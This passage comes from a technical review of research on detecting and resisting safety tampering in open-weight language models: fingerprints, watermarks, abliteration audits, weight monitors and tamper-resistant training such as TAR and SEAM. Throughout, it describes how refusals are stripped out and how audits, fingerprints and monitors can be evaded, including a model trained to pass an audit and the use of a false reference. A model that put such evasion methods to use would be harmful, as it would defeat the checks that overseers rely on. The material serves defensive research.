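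Quantised copies scored 0.97 to 0.99 and ordinary fine-tuned ones 0.68 to 0.93. Two models whose safety training had been broken scored about 0.5, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. Xu and Sheng regard the drop as a forensic signal of safety tampering. But a distilled Llama, trained on another model's answers, scored 0.57 against a 4-bit copy of the original, and a pruned one scored 0.30. A low score could therefore mean that someone removed the model's refusals, or only that they distilled or pruned it.

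### Secret questions and answers

OpenStamp needs a sample of ordinary text. An ownership fingerprint instead uses a secret query that only the owner's model, or a copy of it, should answer in a particular way. The owner sends the query to a suspect service and checks for that answer.

Nasery and colleagues tested ten such schemes against a hostile host that has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but does not know the secret queries. The host wants to hide where the model came from while still serving useful answers. The last column gives the share of the owner's queries that failed to identify the model.

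| Scheme | Source of the fingerprint | Failed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, Perinucleus, Implicit Fingerprints | Training on secret pairs | 100% |
| FPEdit | Direct edits that insert short phrases | 100% |
| EditMF | Direct edits that insert invented facts | 94% |
| ProFLingo, RoFL | A search for odd queries with distinctive answers | 100% |
| MergePrint | A similar search, followed by training | 100% |
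| Domain-specific watermarks | A statistical pattern in answers on one topic | 65% |

In most of these tests, the service kept at least 90 percent of its performance on standard benchmarks. The rates depend on how strictly the owner checks. When the owner accepted FPEdit's phrase anywhere in the answer, about 90 percent of queries failed. With EditMF, asking the same question in several ways reduced failures to about 70 percent on a Llama model.

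The schemes have four weaknesses between them. Seven rely on a memorised answer that must match closely, so small changes in wording can defeat them. Many also leave the model abnormally confident in that answer, which makes the answer easier to spot. Four use unnatural queries, which a host can tell apart from real ones, as it could with RESF's raw prompts. Some leave a statistical pattern that also appears in ordinary answers, where the host can study it.

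These results also mean that a missing fingerprint can't show whether the suspect service is running a different model, a modified copy, or the owner's exact weights while hiding the answer. A fingerprint that appears is no evidence that the weights are intact, since its designers meant it to survive changes.

Nasery and colleagues recommend natural queries, inconspicuous answers, fingerprints that are independent of one another, and a check that does not depend on exact memorisation. *The Shape of Ownership* (September 2026) uses several of these ideas. Its method teaches a model to phrase its conclusions about a chosen topic in certain ways, then combines evidence from many natural questions. The method identified the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and condition tested and produced no false alarms on unmarked models.

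### Forged and overwritten marks

A thief may also try to claim a model by forging a key that seems to reveal a mark in the existing weights, or by writing a new mark over the owner's. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) presents NeuralMark, which is designed to resist both attacks.

The owner picks a secret key, and a hash function turns it into a 256-bit mark. The mark also determines which weights will hold it. The program lines the mark up with the weights of a chosen layer, repeating it as needed, and keeps only the weights that fall beside a 1. With the mark 1010, for example, it would keep the first and third of every four weights. It filters the kept weights the same way several more times, then trains the model so that the owner can use the key to recover the mark from averages of the selected weights.

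Each round keeps about half the weights, so after the four rounds used for image classifiers, a rival with a different key should select only about one in 16 of the owner's selected weights. The hash makes forgery difficult because the rival cannot choose a convenient mark and work backwards to a key. Yao and colleagues accept a claim if the mark is the hash of the key and at least 226 of its 256 bits match (about 88.28 percent). A random key has roughly a 1 in 10^38 chance of matching that well.

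In tests on ResNet-18, forged marks matched 48.6 to 49.4 percent of the bits, about what chance would produce. Two older methods accepted forgeries with a perfect match. When a rival wrote a new mark with 1,000 times the original strength, NeuralMark's original bits all survived, while the three older marks fell to between 50 and 59 percent in one test. Only very aggressive retraining pushed NeuralMark below its limit, and that also ruined the classifier.

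All 256 bits also survived every ordinary fine-tuning test. That is useful to an owner, but it means the mark does not reveal fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues ran their attacks on image classifiers and marked only two language models, both small versions of GPT-2.

### Pairing a robust signal with a fragile one

When a fragile mark fails, a verifier cannot tell whether the model is a changed copy or a different model. A robust mark could show which it is, so it makes sense to use both kinds of mark. In August 2026, Feng and colleagues published Cocktail, which combines the two but protects generated text, not weights.

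Cocktail adds both signals to every token by slightly favouring some tokens over others. The favoured tokens depend only on the previous token for the robust signal, but on all the text so far for the fragile signal. Changing one word early in a text therefore disturbs the robust signal for a token or two, but disturbs the fragile signal all the way to the end.

A detector with the secret keys scores the two signals separately and gives one of three verdicts:

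| Robust signal | Fragile signal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Intact |
| Present | Missing | Tampered |
| Missing | Not considered | No watermark |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the fragile signal detected 89.5 to 100 percent of texts altered by replacing a few words or reversing the sentiment. The best single-signal watermark detected at most 23.1 percent. Edits to the last few words are harder to detect because little text follows them.

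Cocktail adds its signals while the model generates text, so someone who downloads the weights can run them without Cocktail. Its detector also never examines the model, so if a host removed the model's refusals but kept the watermarking program and its keys, the text would still carry both signals and the detector would report "intact".

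## Comparing a model with its original to find removed refusals

Someone who has both the original weights and the modified copy can look directly for the loss of refusals. A missing watermark does not show whether a model still refuses harmful requests, and a changed hash shows only that something in the file is different. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) describes an audit that a platform could run on an uploaded model before anyone uses it. The audit is meant to flag abliterated models, whose weights have been edited to remove the tendency to refuse, and pass models modified for ordinary reasons. That would suit a site such as Hugging Face, where so many models are modified versions of others that an alarm for every change would be useless.

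The audit compares the candidate model with a reference, normally the model it was made from. It computes one number from the two models' activations and another from their weights.

### The activation gap

The program first runs the reference on 500 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless one on a similar topic that starts with the same verb. It records the activations at the last token of every prompt at each layer in the middle third of the model. It uses these to calculate a refusal direction *r_ℓ* for each layer, much as Chu and colleagues did from a model's responses, and scales it to length 1.

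The program then measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie along these directions, in the reference and in the candidate:

separation(*M*) = average over layers of [(mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation) · *r_ℓ*].

The activation gap is the ratio of the two results:

ρ = separation(candidate) / separation(reference).

If the reference has a separation of 8 and the candidate has a separation of 2, ρ is 0.25. An intact model should score near 1, and the value falls towards 0 as refusal disappears. Dividing by the reference's separation lets one threshold work for model families whose activations differ in scale. Xu and Sheng's ownership fingerprint also uses refusal directions, but it measures the angle between two models' directions rather than how much of the original separation is left.

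Abliteration also makes activations smaller overall, which could lower ρ by itself. Hurtado checked this by scaling all activations to the same length. In the models tested, ρ rose only from 0.04–0.24 to 0.07–0.32, so most of the drop came from a change in direction.

### The weight-recovery energy

The other number depends only on the weights. For the matrices through which the attention and MLP parts write to the residual stream, the program subtracts the candidate's weights from the reference's. It then splits each difference Δ*W* into components, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. The singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on give the sizes of these components, from largest to smallest. The weight-recovery energy is the largest component's share of the total, using squared sizes:

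*E_1* = σ_1² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + σ_3² + …).

For example, if the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, *E_1* is 9 / (9 + 1 + 1), or about 0.82. If all three were equal, it would be 1/3. The program averages *E_1* over all the matrices it examines.

The usual form of abliteration removes a single direction from a matrix's output, so nearly all of the change is in one component and *E_1* is close to 1. Harmless fine-tuning more often spreads the change over many components. At a threshold of 0.5, *E_1* alone flagged 90 percent of the models without refusals and 22 percent of the harmless ones.

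*E_1* does not depend on the size of the change. Doubling every entry in Δ*W* multiplies all the squared singular values by four, which leaves *E_1* the same. A high value therefore means that an edit is concentrated, not that it is large or harmful.

### Combining the two signals

The activation gap can miss a model whose refusals someone has removed along several directions at once, because a single direction captures only part of such a change. It is also less reliable for reasoning models, which may decide whether to refuse while writing out their reasoning, after the last token of the prompt. Hurtado found that both kinds of edit remain concentrated in the weights, so *E_1* still detects them. The activation gap helps rule out removed refusals in models with a concentrated but harmless edit.

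To combine the signals, the program subtracts the average of each one over a set of known models and divides by its standard deviation, an operation written *z*. The score is

*s* = *z*(−ρ) + *z*(*E_1*).

A candidate whose ρ is 1.5 standard deviations below average and whose *E_1* is 0.5 above average scores 2. Higher scores are more suspicious.

Hurtado calls the signals complementary partly because ρ and *E_1* have a correlation of −0.41. But removing refusals lowers ρ and raises *E_1*, so the correlation should be negative if the two signals tend to agree. It is more convincing that the combined score works better than either signal alone.

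In one control experiment, removing a direction at right angles to the refusal direction left ρ at about 0.99 and produced an *E_1* of 1.0. Hurtado counts this as a case where a change is visible in the weights but not in the activations. However, the edited model gave no unsafe answers, so the activation gap correctly passed it. The experiment can therefore be read as mainly confirming that *E_1* responds to concentrated edits whether or not they do harm.

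### Results on public models

Hurtado compiled a registry of 273 public models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek, and had time to fully process 71 of them on a single workstation. Hurtado used Qwen3Guard, a model that judges whether answers are safe, to identify 57 that had lost their refusals, and left out the 14 that still refused. For comparison, the evaluation included 37 harmlessly modified models: 26 fine-tuned models, 9 merges (models that combine the weights of several others) and 2 instruction-tuned models. A different judging model agreed with Qwen3Guard on 55 of the 59 models it checked.

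The main measure is AUROC, another name for the AUC that Hoque and colleagues used. It is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 57 models in one group with each of the 37 in the other gives 2,109 pairs. An AUROC of 0.95 means the model without refusals scored higher than the harmless one in about 2,000 of them.

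AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, but a platform has to choose one. To test whether a threshold would work on unfamiliar models, Hurtado set it using all but one model family, tested it on the family left out, and repeated this for each family.

| Score | AUROC, all models | Detected, held-out families | False alarms, held-out families | Balanced accuracy, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
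| Both signals | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 89% |
| Activation gap only | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 78% |
| Weight-recovery energy only | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 81% |

Balanced accuracy is again the average of the audit's accuracy on the two groups. When Hurtado set the threshold using all the families together, the audit caught 53 of the 57 models without refusals and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones. Those 5 were 2 of the 9 merges and 3 of the 26 fine-tuned models, which are too few to confirm Hurtado's claim that the errors were concentrated in merges.

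The small sample makes the false-alarm rate very uncertain. For held-out families, the 95 percent confidence interval is 3 to 22 percent. If one in 100 uploaded models had lost its refusals and the audit caught 90 percent of those, about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct, with a range of about 4 to 23 percent across that interval. Hurtado therefore proposes reviewing flagged models manually instead of rejecting them automatically.

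The harmless group also included no models with extra safety training, which can produce the same concentrated change in the weights as abliteration. Hurtado tested this separately by training an abliterated model to refuse again. Its refusal rate rose to 100 percent, compared with 12 percent without the training, but *E_1* was still 1.0. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher on a site that hosts many models with extra safety training.

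The harmless group also had no quantised models, and the 14 excluded models could have been difficult cases. *E_1* would probably be high even if someone had tried to remove a model's refusals and failed.

### False references and a model trained to pass

The audit can still work when the auditor picks the wrong reference model by mistake. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one it came from, *E_1* fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the abliteration.

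An uploader can defeat the audit by naming an already abliterated model as the original. Both models have then had their refusals removed, so both signals look normal. This worked for both models Hurtado tried, with ρ at 0.69 and 0.73, and required no training. The platform therefore has to choose the reference model itself and confirm that it is genuine, for example with the publisher's signature. Hurtado also suggests auditing the reference for missing refusals but has not tested this, and that audit would need its own trusted reference.

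The audit also failed on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that Hurtado trained specifically to pass it. The model's *E_1* of 0.29 and ρ of 1.82 both looked harmless, but it gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. It kept most of its abilities, scoring 58 percent on a general knowledge test, against 59 percent for the original, and 51 percent on school maths, against 57 percent.

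This result comes from a single small model, so it shows that evasion is possible but not how hard it would be with larger models. Evasion is unlikely to happen by accident, since *E_1* stayed high in six Qwen models that lost their refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. But anyone who controls the weights and knows how the audit works could try it, so passing the audit is weak evidence about a model from someone with a reason to deceive.

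### WeightWatch

The weight signal comes from WeightWatch, a program designed to monitor a model while people use it (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025, *Watch the Weights*). WeightWatch also splits the weight difference into components, but it keeps the output directions of the 20 largest components in each matrix. As the model runs, the program measures how closely each token's activations line up with each direction. It records the lowest and highest values in ordinary conversations, and flags an input if any token's value falls outside that range.

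The false-alarm rate falls as the program sees more conversations. Suppose it has already recorded *n* − 1 ordinary inputs. For any one direction, the next ordinary input has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new low and a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

2*t*/*n*.

For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, the limit is 4 percent. The measured rates in the backdoor tests were below 1 percent.

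In those tests, the models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The paper's detailed results show that WeightWatch flagged at least 93 percent of the triggered conversations in eight of the nine setups and 67 percent in the ninth, although the paper elsewhere gives the range for all nine as 93 to 100 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words that also appear in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the experiment with different triggers, the rate rose only to 70 percent. In another test, WeightWatch flagged between 36 and 95 percent of conversations about topics that three models had supposedly been made to forget.

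WeightWatch can therefore catch a hidden behaviour that a test of ordinary refusals would miss. However, it raises an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger, so it cannot show in advance that a model has no hidden behaviour. It also needs the original weights. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method is "not adversarially robust" and expect that somebody who knew about it could evade it. The evasion they have in mind, though, would leave an unusually large weight difference that a separate check could detect.

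### A scan that can work without the original

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scan whose basic version needs no reference. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts, such as harmful content, and measures how well the model's activations separate the two kinds of prompt:

separation = (mean for harmful prompts − mean for harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation.

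If the means are 10 and 4 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the separation is 4. The scan passes a model if its separation is above 3.5 on every concept, and treats a separation below 2 as a sign that safety training is missing. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU.

An optional step compares the candidate with a stored record of the model it is said to be. The candidate fails if the cosine similarity between the two models' directions is below 0.8 (1 means identical) or if the separation has changed by more than 20 percent.

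Messenger tested 14 models. On harmful content, the basic scan gave scores below 1.4 to two base models without safety training and to two models fine-tuned on data with the refusals filtered out. An abliterated Llama scored 3.33, low enough for a warning. But an abliterated Gemma scored 4.54 despite complying with all 20 harmful test prompts, and DarkIdol, an uncensored Llama, scored 5.45 despite complying with 19.

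The paper's figures cast doubt on Messenger's claim that the comparison step catches the Gemma model. At the layer the scan would normally check, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15 percent, both within the limits. The similarity dropped as low as 0.70, but only at other layers. Neither step detects DarkIdol, which kept both the separation and the direction of the original. Messenger therefore recommends testing a model's answers as well.

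The basic scan classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when Messenger recalculated the thresholds without the model under test. One of the four errors was arguably correct, because the scan gave a low score to a Mistral model that was labelled as instruction-tuned but complied with 95 percent of the harmful prompts. The scores are also imprecise because the scan used only 16 pairs of prompts. The 95 percent confidence interval included the passing threshold of 3.5 for 26 of the 42 combinations of model and concept.

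On the larger set of models that Hurtado used, the basic scan detected only 35 percent of the models without refusals, with 6 percent false alarms. The comparison step detected 42 percent, with 20 percent false alarms. The activation gap detected 83 percent, probably in part because it measures separation along the original model's refusal direction. The basic scan finds a new direction for each candidate, so a model can lose its original refusal direction and still score well along another.

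The scan seems to tolerate quantisation. In an earlier test, Messenger found that storing Llama 3.1 8B in 4 bits changed its separation by at most 4.4 percent.

### Telling harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning

Neither of Hurtado's signals identifies what someone trained a model to do. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, try to work this out from the weight difference. Their method, TRACE, starts by fine-tuning many copies of the original model. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some learn to refuse them, and the rest learn ordinary tasks such as maths and programming. The program averages the weight changes within each group. It then describes an unknown model's change as a mixture:

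Δ*W* ≈ *a*·*C* + *b*·*N*.

*C* is the average change from harmful training, and *N* is the midpoint between the averages of the other two groups. Neither *a* nor *b* can be negative. The score is *a* / (*a* + *b*), so a model with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.9 scores 0.25.

The most useful test compared pairs of models trained on the same harmful prompts, one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99. *E_1* could not make this distinction in Hurtado's test of extra safety training. TRACE scores also tended to be higher for models that were vulnerable to more attacks, though the strength of this relationship varied between model families.

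TRACE detects only the kinds of change it has examples of. For models with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, its AUROC was 0.23, so the backdoored models usually looked safer than the clean ones. Adding backdoored models to the examples raised the AUROC to 0.72. Bao and colleagues made all the fine-tuned models in these tests themselves and did not include abliterated ones, so it is unclear how well TRACE would work on the models Hurtado collected.

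Bao and colleagues also report an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.66 for WeightWatch on harmful fine-tuning, but this is not a fair test of the original method. The changes in their models were in different matrices from the ones WeightWatch examines, so they had to adapt it, and their version scores the weights without monitoring activations.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the internal activations of the original and the candidate on 10 to 30 ordinary prompts, after filtering out differences that seem to reflect only writing style. The main tests used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on data that included harmful medical advice. CANARY separated contaminated models from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.0, even when only 1 percent of the training examples were harmful and the harm did not yet show up in the model's answers.

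The results were weaker for small LoRA adapters, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86. Parekh explains that an adapter limits how far the weights can move, which leaves a smaller difference to detect. When Bao and colleagues rebuilt CANARY from its published description and ran it on LoRA versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they got only 0.66 to 0.73. Their version may differ from the original, but LoRA is commonly used to fine-tune models of this size, so the lower figures may be closer to what a platform could expect.

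## Models trained to resist modification or to collapse under it: TAR and SEAM

An audit for removed refusals starts after someone has changed the model, but a developer can also act before release by training the model so that attempts to remove its safeguards fail or ruin the model. This training is meant to provide tamper resistance, but a model that visibly breaks might also provide tamper evidence.

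### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They assume that the attacker has the weights and can run 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. They exclude attackers with a large share of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch, because those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

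TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then trains it further with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might. In the outer loop, it measures how well the safeguard survived in the copy and adjusts the original model's weights θ to improve the result. The goal is to minimise

λ_TR · average over attacks of *L*_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · *L*_retain(θ).

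*L*_TR is high when the safeguard has failed after the simulated attack. *L*_retain is high when the model predicts ordinary text badly, or when its activations on that text drift from the starting model's. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect all 64 inner steps takes a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If lowering a weight in the attacked copy would help preserve the safeguard, TAR lowers the same weight in the original.

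The choice of *L*_TR strongly affected how long the resistance lasted. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's error, it learned to disrupt only the first few inner steps, and the attack then recovered. Rewarding high entropy (predictions spread over many possible tokens) on the dangerous text eventually made the resistance last through the whole inner loop.

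In the main TAR experiments, researchers tried to keep Llama-3-8B-Instruct from correctly answering multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They attacked the model in 28 ways, mostly with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and sometimes with 5,000. Random guessing would score 25 percent on the questions.

| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Best alternative, average after attacks | Other knowledge, original and TAR |
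|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 24.0% | 31.3% | 57.2% | 67.3%, 54.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 42.3% | 68.2%, 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 39.4% | 68.2%, 55.8% |

TAR kept the scores close to chance on average, but lowered scores in other subjects by 10 to 12 percentage points. It failed against the two attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that need less compute and include LoRA. This is a serious gap because many people fine-tune models this way.

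The results for refusals were much weaker. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9 percent of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. (The TAR figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7 percent.) TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack. The claim that TAR resists thousands of steps therefore rests on the knowledge experiments and has little bearing on refusals.

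### Making harmful fine-tuning destroy the model

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue that defences such as TAR make harmful fine-tuning harder but leave the model able to learn from harmful data. Their method, SEAM, trains a model so that learning from harmful data also degrades its general ability. They credit the idea of a self-destructing model to Henderson and colleagues (2023).

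SEAM relies on gradients, which show how a model's error changes as its weights change. Let *g_a* be the gradient of the error on harmful examples and *g_b* the gradient of the error on ordinary ones. SEAM adds the cosine of the angle between them to the quantity that training minimises:

*L*_sd = (*g_a* · *g_b*) / (‖*g_a*‖ ‖*g_b*‖).

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so training pushes them apart. An attacker who takes a small harmful step of size η changes the error on ordinary examples by approximately

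−η (*g_a* · *g_b*).

Suppose the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine of −0.5. Their dot product is −3, so a step of size 0.01 raises the ordinary error by 0.03. If the cosine were +0.5, the same step would lower it by 0.03.

The full objective has two more terms:

*L* = *L*_ul + α*L*_up + β*L*_sd.

*L*_ul raises the error on harmful examples before release, so that an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in taking them. *L*_up trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests. Minimising *L*_sd directly would require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate its gradient by comparing *g_a* and *g_b* at slightly different weights.

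When the model was trained without *L*_sd, attacks no longer reduced its general ability, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse. A model trained without *L*_up performed close to chance on general tests.

SEAM was tested on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main comparisons, against TAR, RMU, RepNoise, Vaccine and Targeted Vaccine, used Llama 2 7B. Before any attack, SEAM lowered that model's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8 percent. The model could also still learn ordinary tasks. After fine-tuning on news classification, it scored 89.7 percent with SEAM and 90.0 percent without it.

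Under harmful fine-tuning at five levels of intensity, SEAM had the lowest harmfulness scores of all the defences. A harder test used kinds of harmful content that SEAM had not seen in training:

| Intensity of harmful fine-tuning | Harmfulness, ordinary model | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, ordinary model | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 3.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
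| Level 1 (mildest) | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| Level 2 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| Level 3 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| Level 4 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| Level 5 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 percent while its general ability stays above 30 percent. No attack in their main series met both conditions, but the mildest attack in the table did, with a harmfulness of 11.7 percent and almost no loss of ability. SEAM still did much better than the ordinary model, but it is weak against mild attacks, which do not make it collapse.

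### Whether collapse counts as a signal

A self-destructing model resembles the canary in StackGuard, since the attack also damages something that is easy to observe. But StackGuard's check runs on the machine of the person it protects, whereas SEAM's collapse happens on the attacker's machine. The attacker can delete the ruined model and download a fresh copy. The publisher does not find out, because it cannot observe a model on someone else's computer. Other users are also unlikely to see the ruined copy, since there is little reason to distribute a model that no longer works.

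A company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' data is in a better position because it has the resulting model and can test it. A sudden loss of ability could prompt the company to inspect the customer's data, though it would first need to rule out ordinary causes, such as badly chosen training settings.

A tamperer who avoids the collapse leaves no such sign. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned SEAM on mostly ordinary data with some harmful examples mixed in. When 20 percent of the data was harmful, SEAM remained resistant, with a harmfulness score of 9.5 percent compared with 76.6 percent for the ordinary model. But its general ability score was 50.8 percent, almost the same as before the attack. They describe the loss of ability in this test as gradual and growing with the share of harmful data, yet the scores stayed between 50.7 and 52.6 percent. Checking for collapse would not have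 detected any of these attempts.

The SEAM paper also leaves open whether the method would work on very large models, or against attacks designed to get around the self-destruction while preserving the model's abilities.

### Claimed and independently tested resistance

These defences often perform worse when tested by researchers other than their developers. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites the review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When others tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

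Part of the reason is probably that developers improve a defence against the same attacks they later use to test it. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their 28 attacks after finding that they broke earlier versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it doesn't show how well the finished version will resist an attack its developers did not think of. A step count also doesn't measure how much each step changes the model.

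Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attacks without fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests on models protected by TAR or SEAM from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. They propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which trains a model under simulated abliteration, the removal of its refusals. Adding ART to a TAR-protected Llama model reduced the success rate after abliteration from 83 to 67 percent, which is still high.

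In the same paper, Kuo and colleagues independently tested SEAM against fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 73.4 percent of the time on the SEAM model, compared with 76.6 percent on an undefended model and 50.4 percent on one trained with TAR. They trained SEAM on different data from the original, which may partly explain its weak result.

*TamperBench* is a broader attempt to test models on equal terms. Its June 2026 version covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. It uses nine forms of tampering. Eight fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless data, and the ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

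For each combination of model and form of tampering, a program ran 40 trials with different settings, for a total of 7,560. It kept the trial that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 percent. Harmfulness was measured with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly they comply with a harmful request.

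The limit on lost ability excludes models that comply but are no longer very useful. Without this limit, the search reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent. Qwen3-8B had no self-destruct training, so a collapse after fine-tuning does not show that someone triggered a defence like SEAM.

When tampering could lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10 percent of its starting value, the worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for every model. The TAR model's harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama's, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 0.45 for the original. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Because of this low starting score, the tampered TAR model only had to stay above about 0.16 to meet the limit.

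Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. TAR reduced average harmfulness under malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two. They did not test SEAM but did test SDD, another method meant to make a model's answers worse after harmful fine-tuning. On two of the models, average harmfulness with SDD was within 0.04 of the undefended score.

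Some of these defences did better against the weaker attacks they were designed for. Booster, with its settings tuned for the attack, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker could take at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent of the data was harmful. This could help a company that limits and filters what its customers train on, but it is little help with a downloaded model, where the attacker decides when to stop training.

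The benchmark's experiments concern refusals and do not test models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place. The evidence on such models is more encouraging.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and SEAM modify a model after pretraining, the stage in which it is trained on a huge collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text related to biological threats before pretraining. An attacker then has to supply the missing information, rather than just undo the refusals of a model that already has it.

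Their filter searches each document for terms from a list. It either removes documents with two or more of these terms or passes them to a small classifier, which decides whether to keep them. The stricter version removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training computation.

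The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the post-training defences they compared, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

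This is the best evidence for durable resistance among these methods, but it also comes from the developers' own tests. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which many people could afford. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, and suggest that an attacker would find good training data harder to get than computing time. The dataset and questions they used had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to make. How much data a real attacker would need is unknown.

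The models were also fairly weak and had not been trained as chatbots, and the tests measured only whether they could pick out or recognise correct answers. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use the passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

Filtering training data seems to work much better for removing precise knowledge than for removing general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Willingness to comply with a harmful request does not depend on a small set of facts, so removing documents may not prevent it. Someone could therefore still remove a filtered model's refusals,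 and the change would not be detectable from the missing knowledge. Filtering would reduce the resulting harm on the filtered topics, but perhaps not on others.

They also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, expecting this to make the real facts harder to recover. It gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions.

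### False answers after refusals are gone

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, August 2026) describes a defence that assumes an attacker will succeed in removing a model's refusals. The released model still refuses hazardous requests, but it has been trained to give fluent, wrong answers to them once its refusals are removed.

Like TAR, the training simulates the attack. Its first stage minimises

*L* = *L*_decoy + *L*_refuse + 2*L*_KL.

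*L*_decoy is low when the model produces a prepared false answer while its refusals are temporarily switched off. *L*_refuse and *L*_KL apply to the model in its normal state and keep its refusals and harmless answers close to the original model's. A second stage attacks the model, samples its answers and trains it to prefer the flawed ones.

Seven of the eight models tested met the criteria set in advance. After an attack removed their refusals, 51 to 90 percent of their answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that an AI judge considered fatal to the procedure. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same kind of attack. A human expert confirmed most of these verdicts but also found fatal flaws that the judge had missed, particularly in the undefended models' answers. Adjusting for the expert's findings roughly halves the estimated benefit.

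An attacker who combines many answers can sometimes recover a complete, correct procedure. In tests of 24 requests per model, this worked for 8.3 percent of requests with Qwen3-14B and 62.5 percent with Qwen3.5-27B. An outside source of correct information weakens the defence considerably, and a public copy of the undefended original makes it pointless. For these reasons, Russinovich proposes the defence only for new models.

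The false answers carry no visible mark, since the attacker could use one to identify and discard them, and the publisher receives no alert. In NeuroPots, by contrast, a checksum detects changes to the decoy neurons and triggers an alarm.

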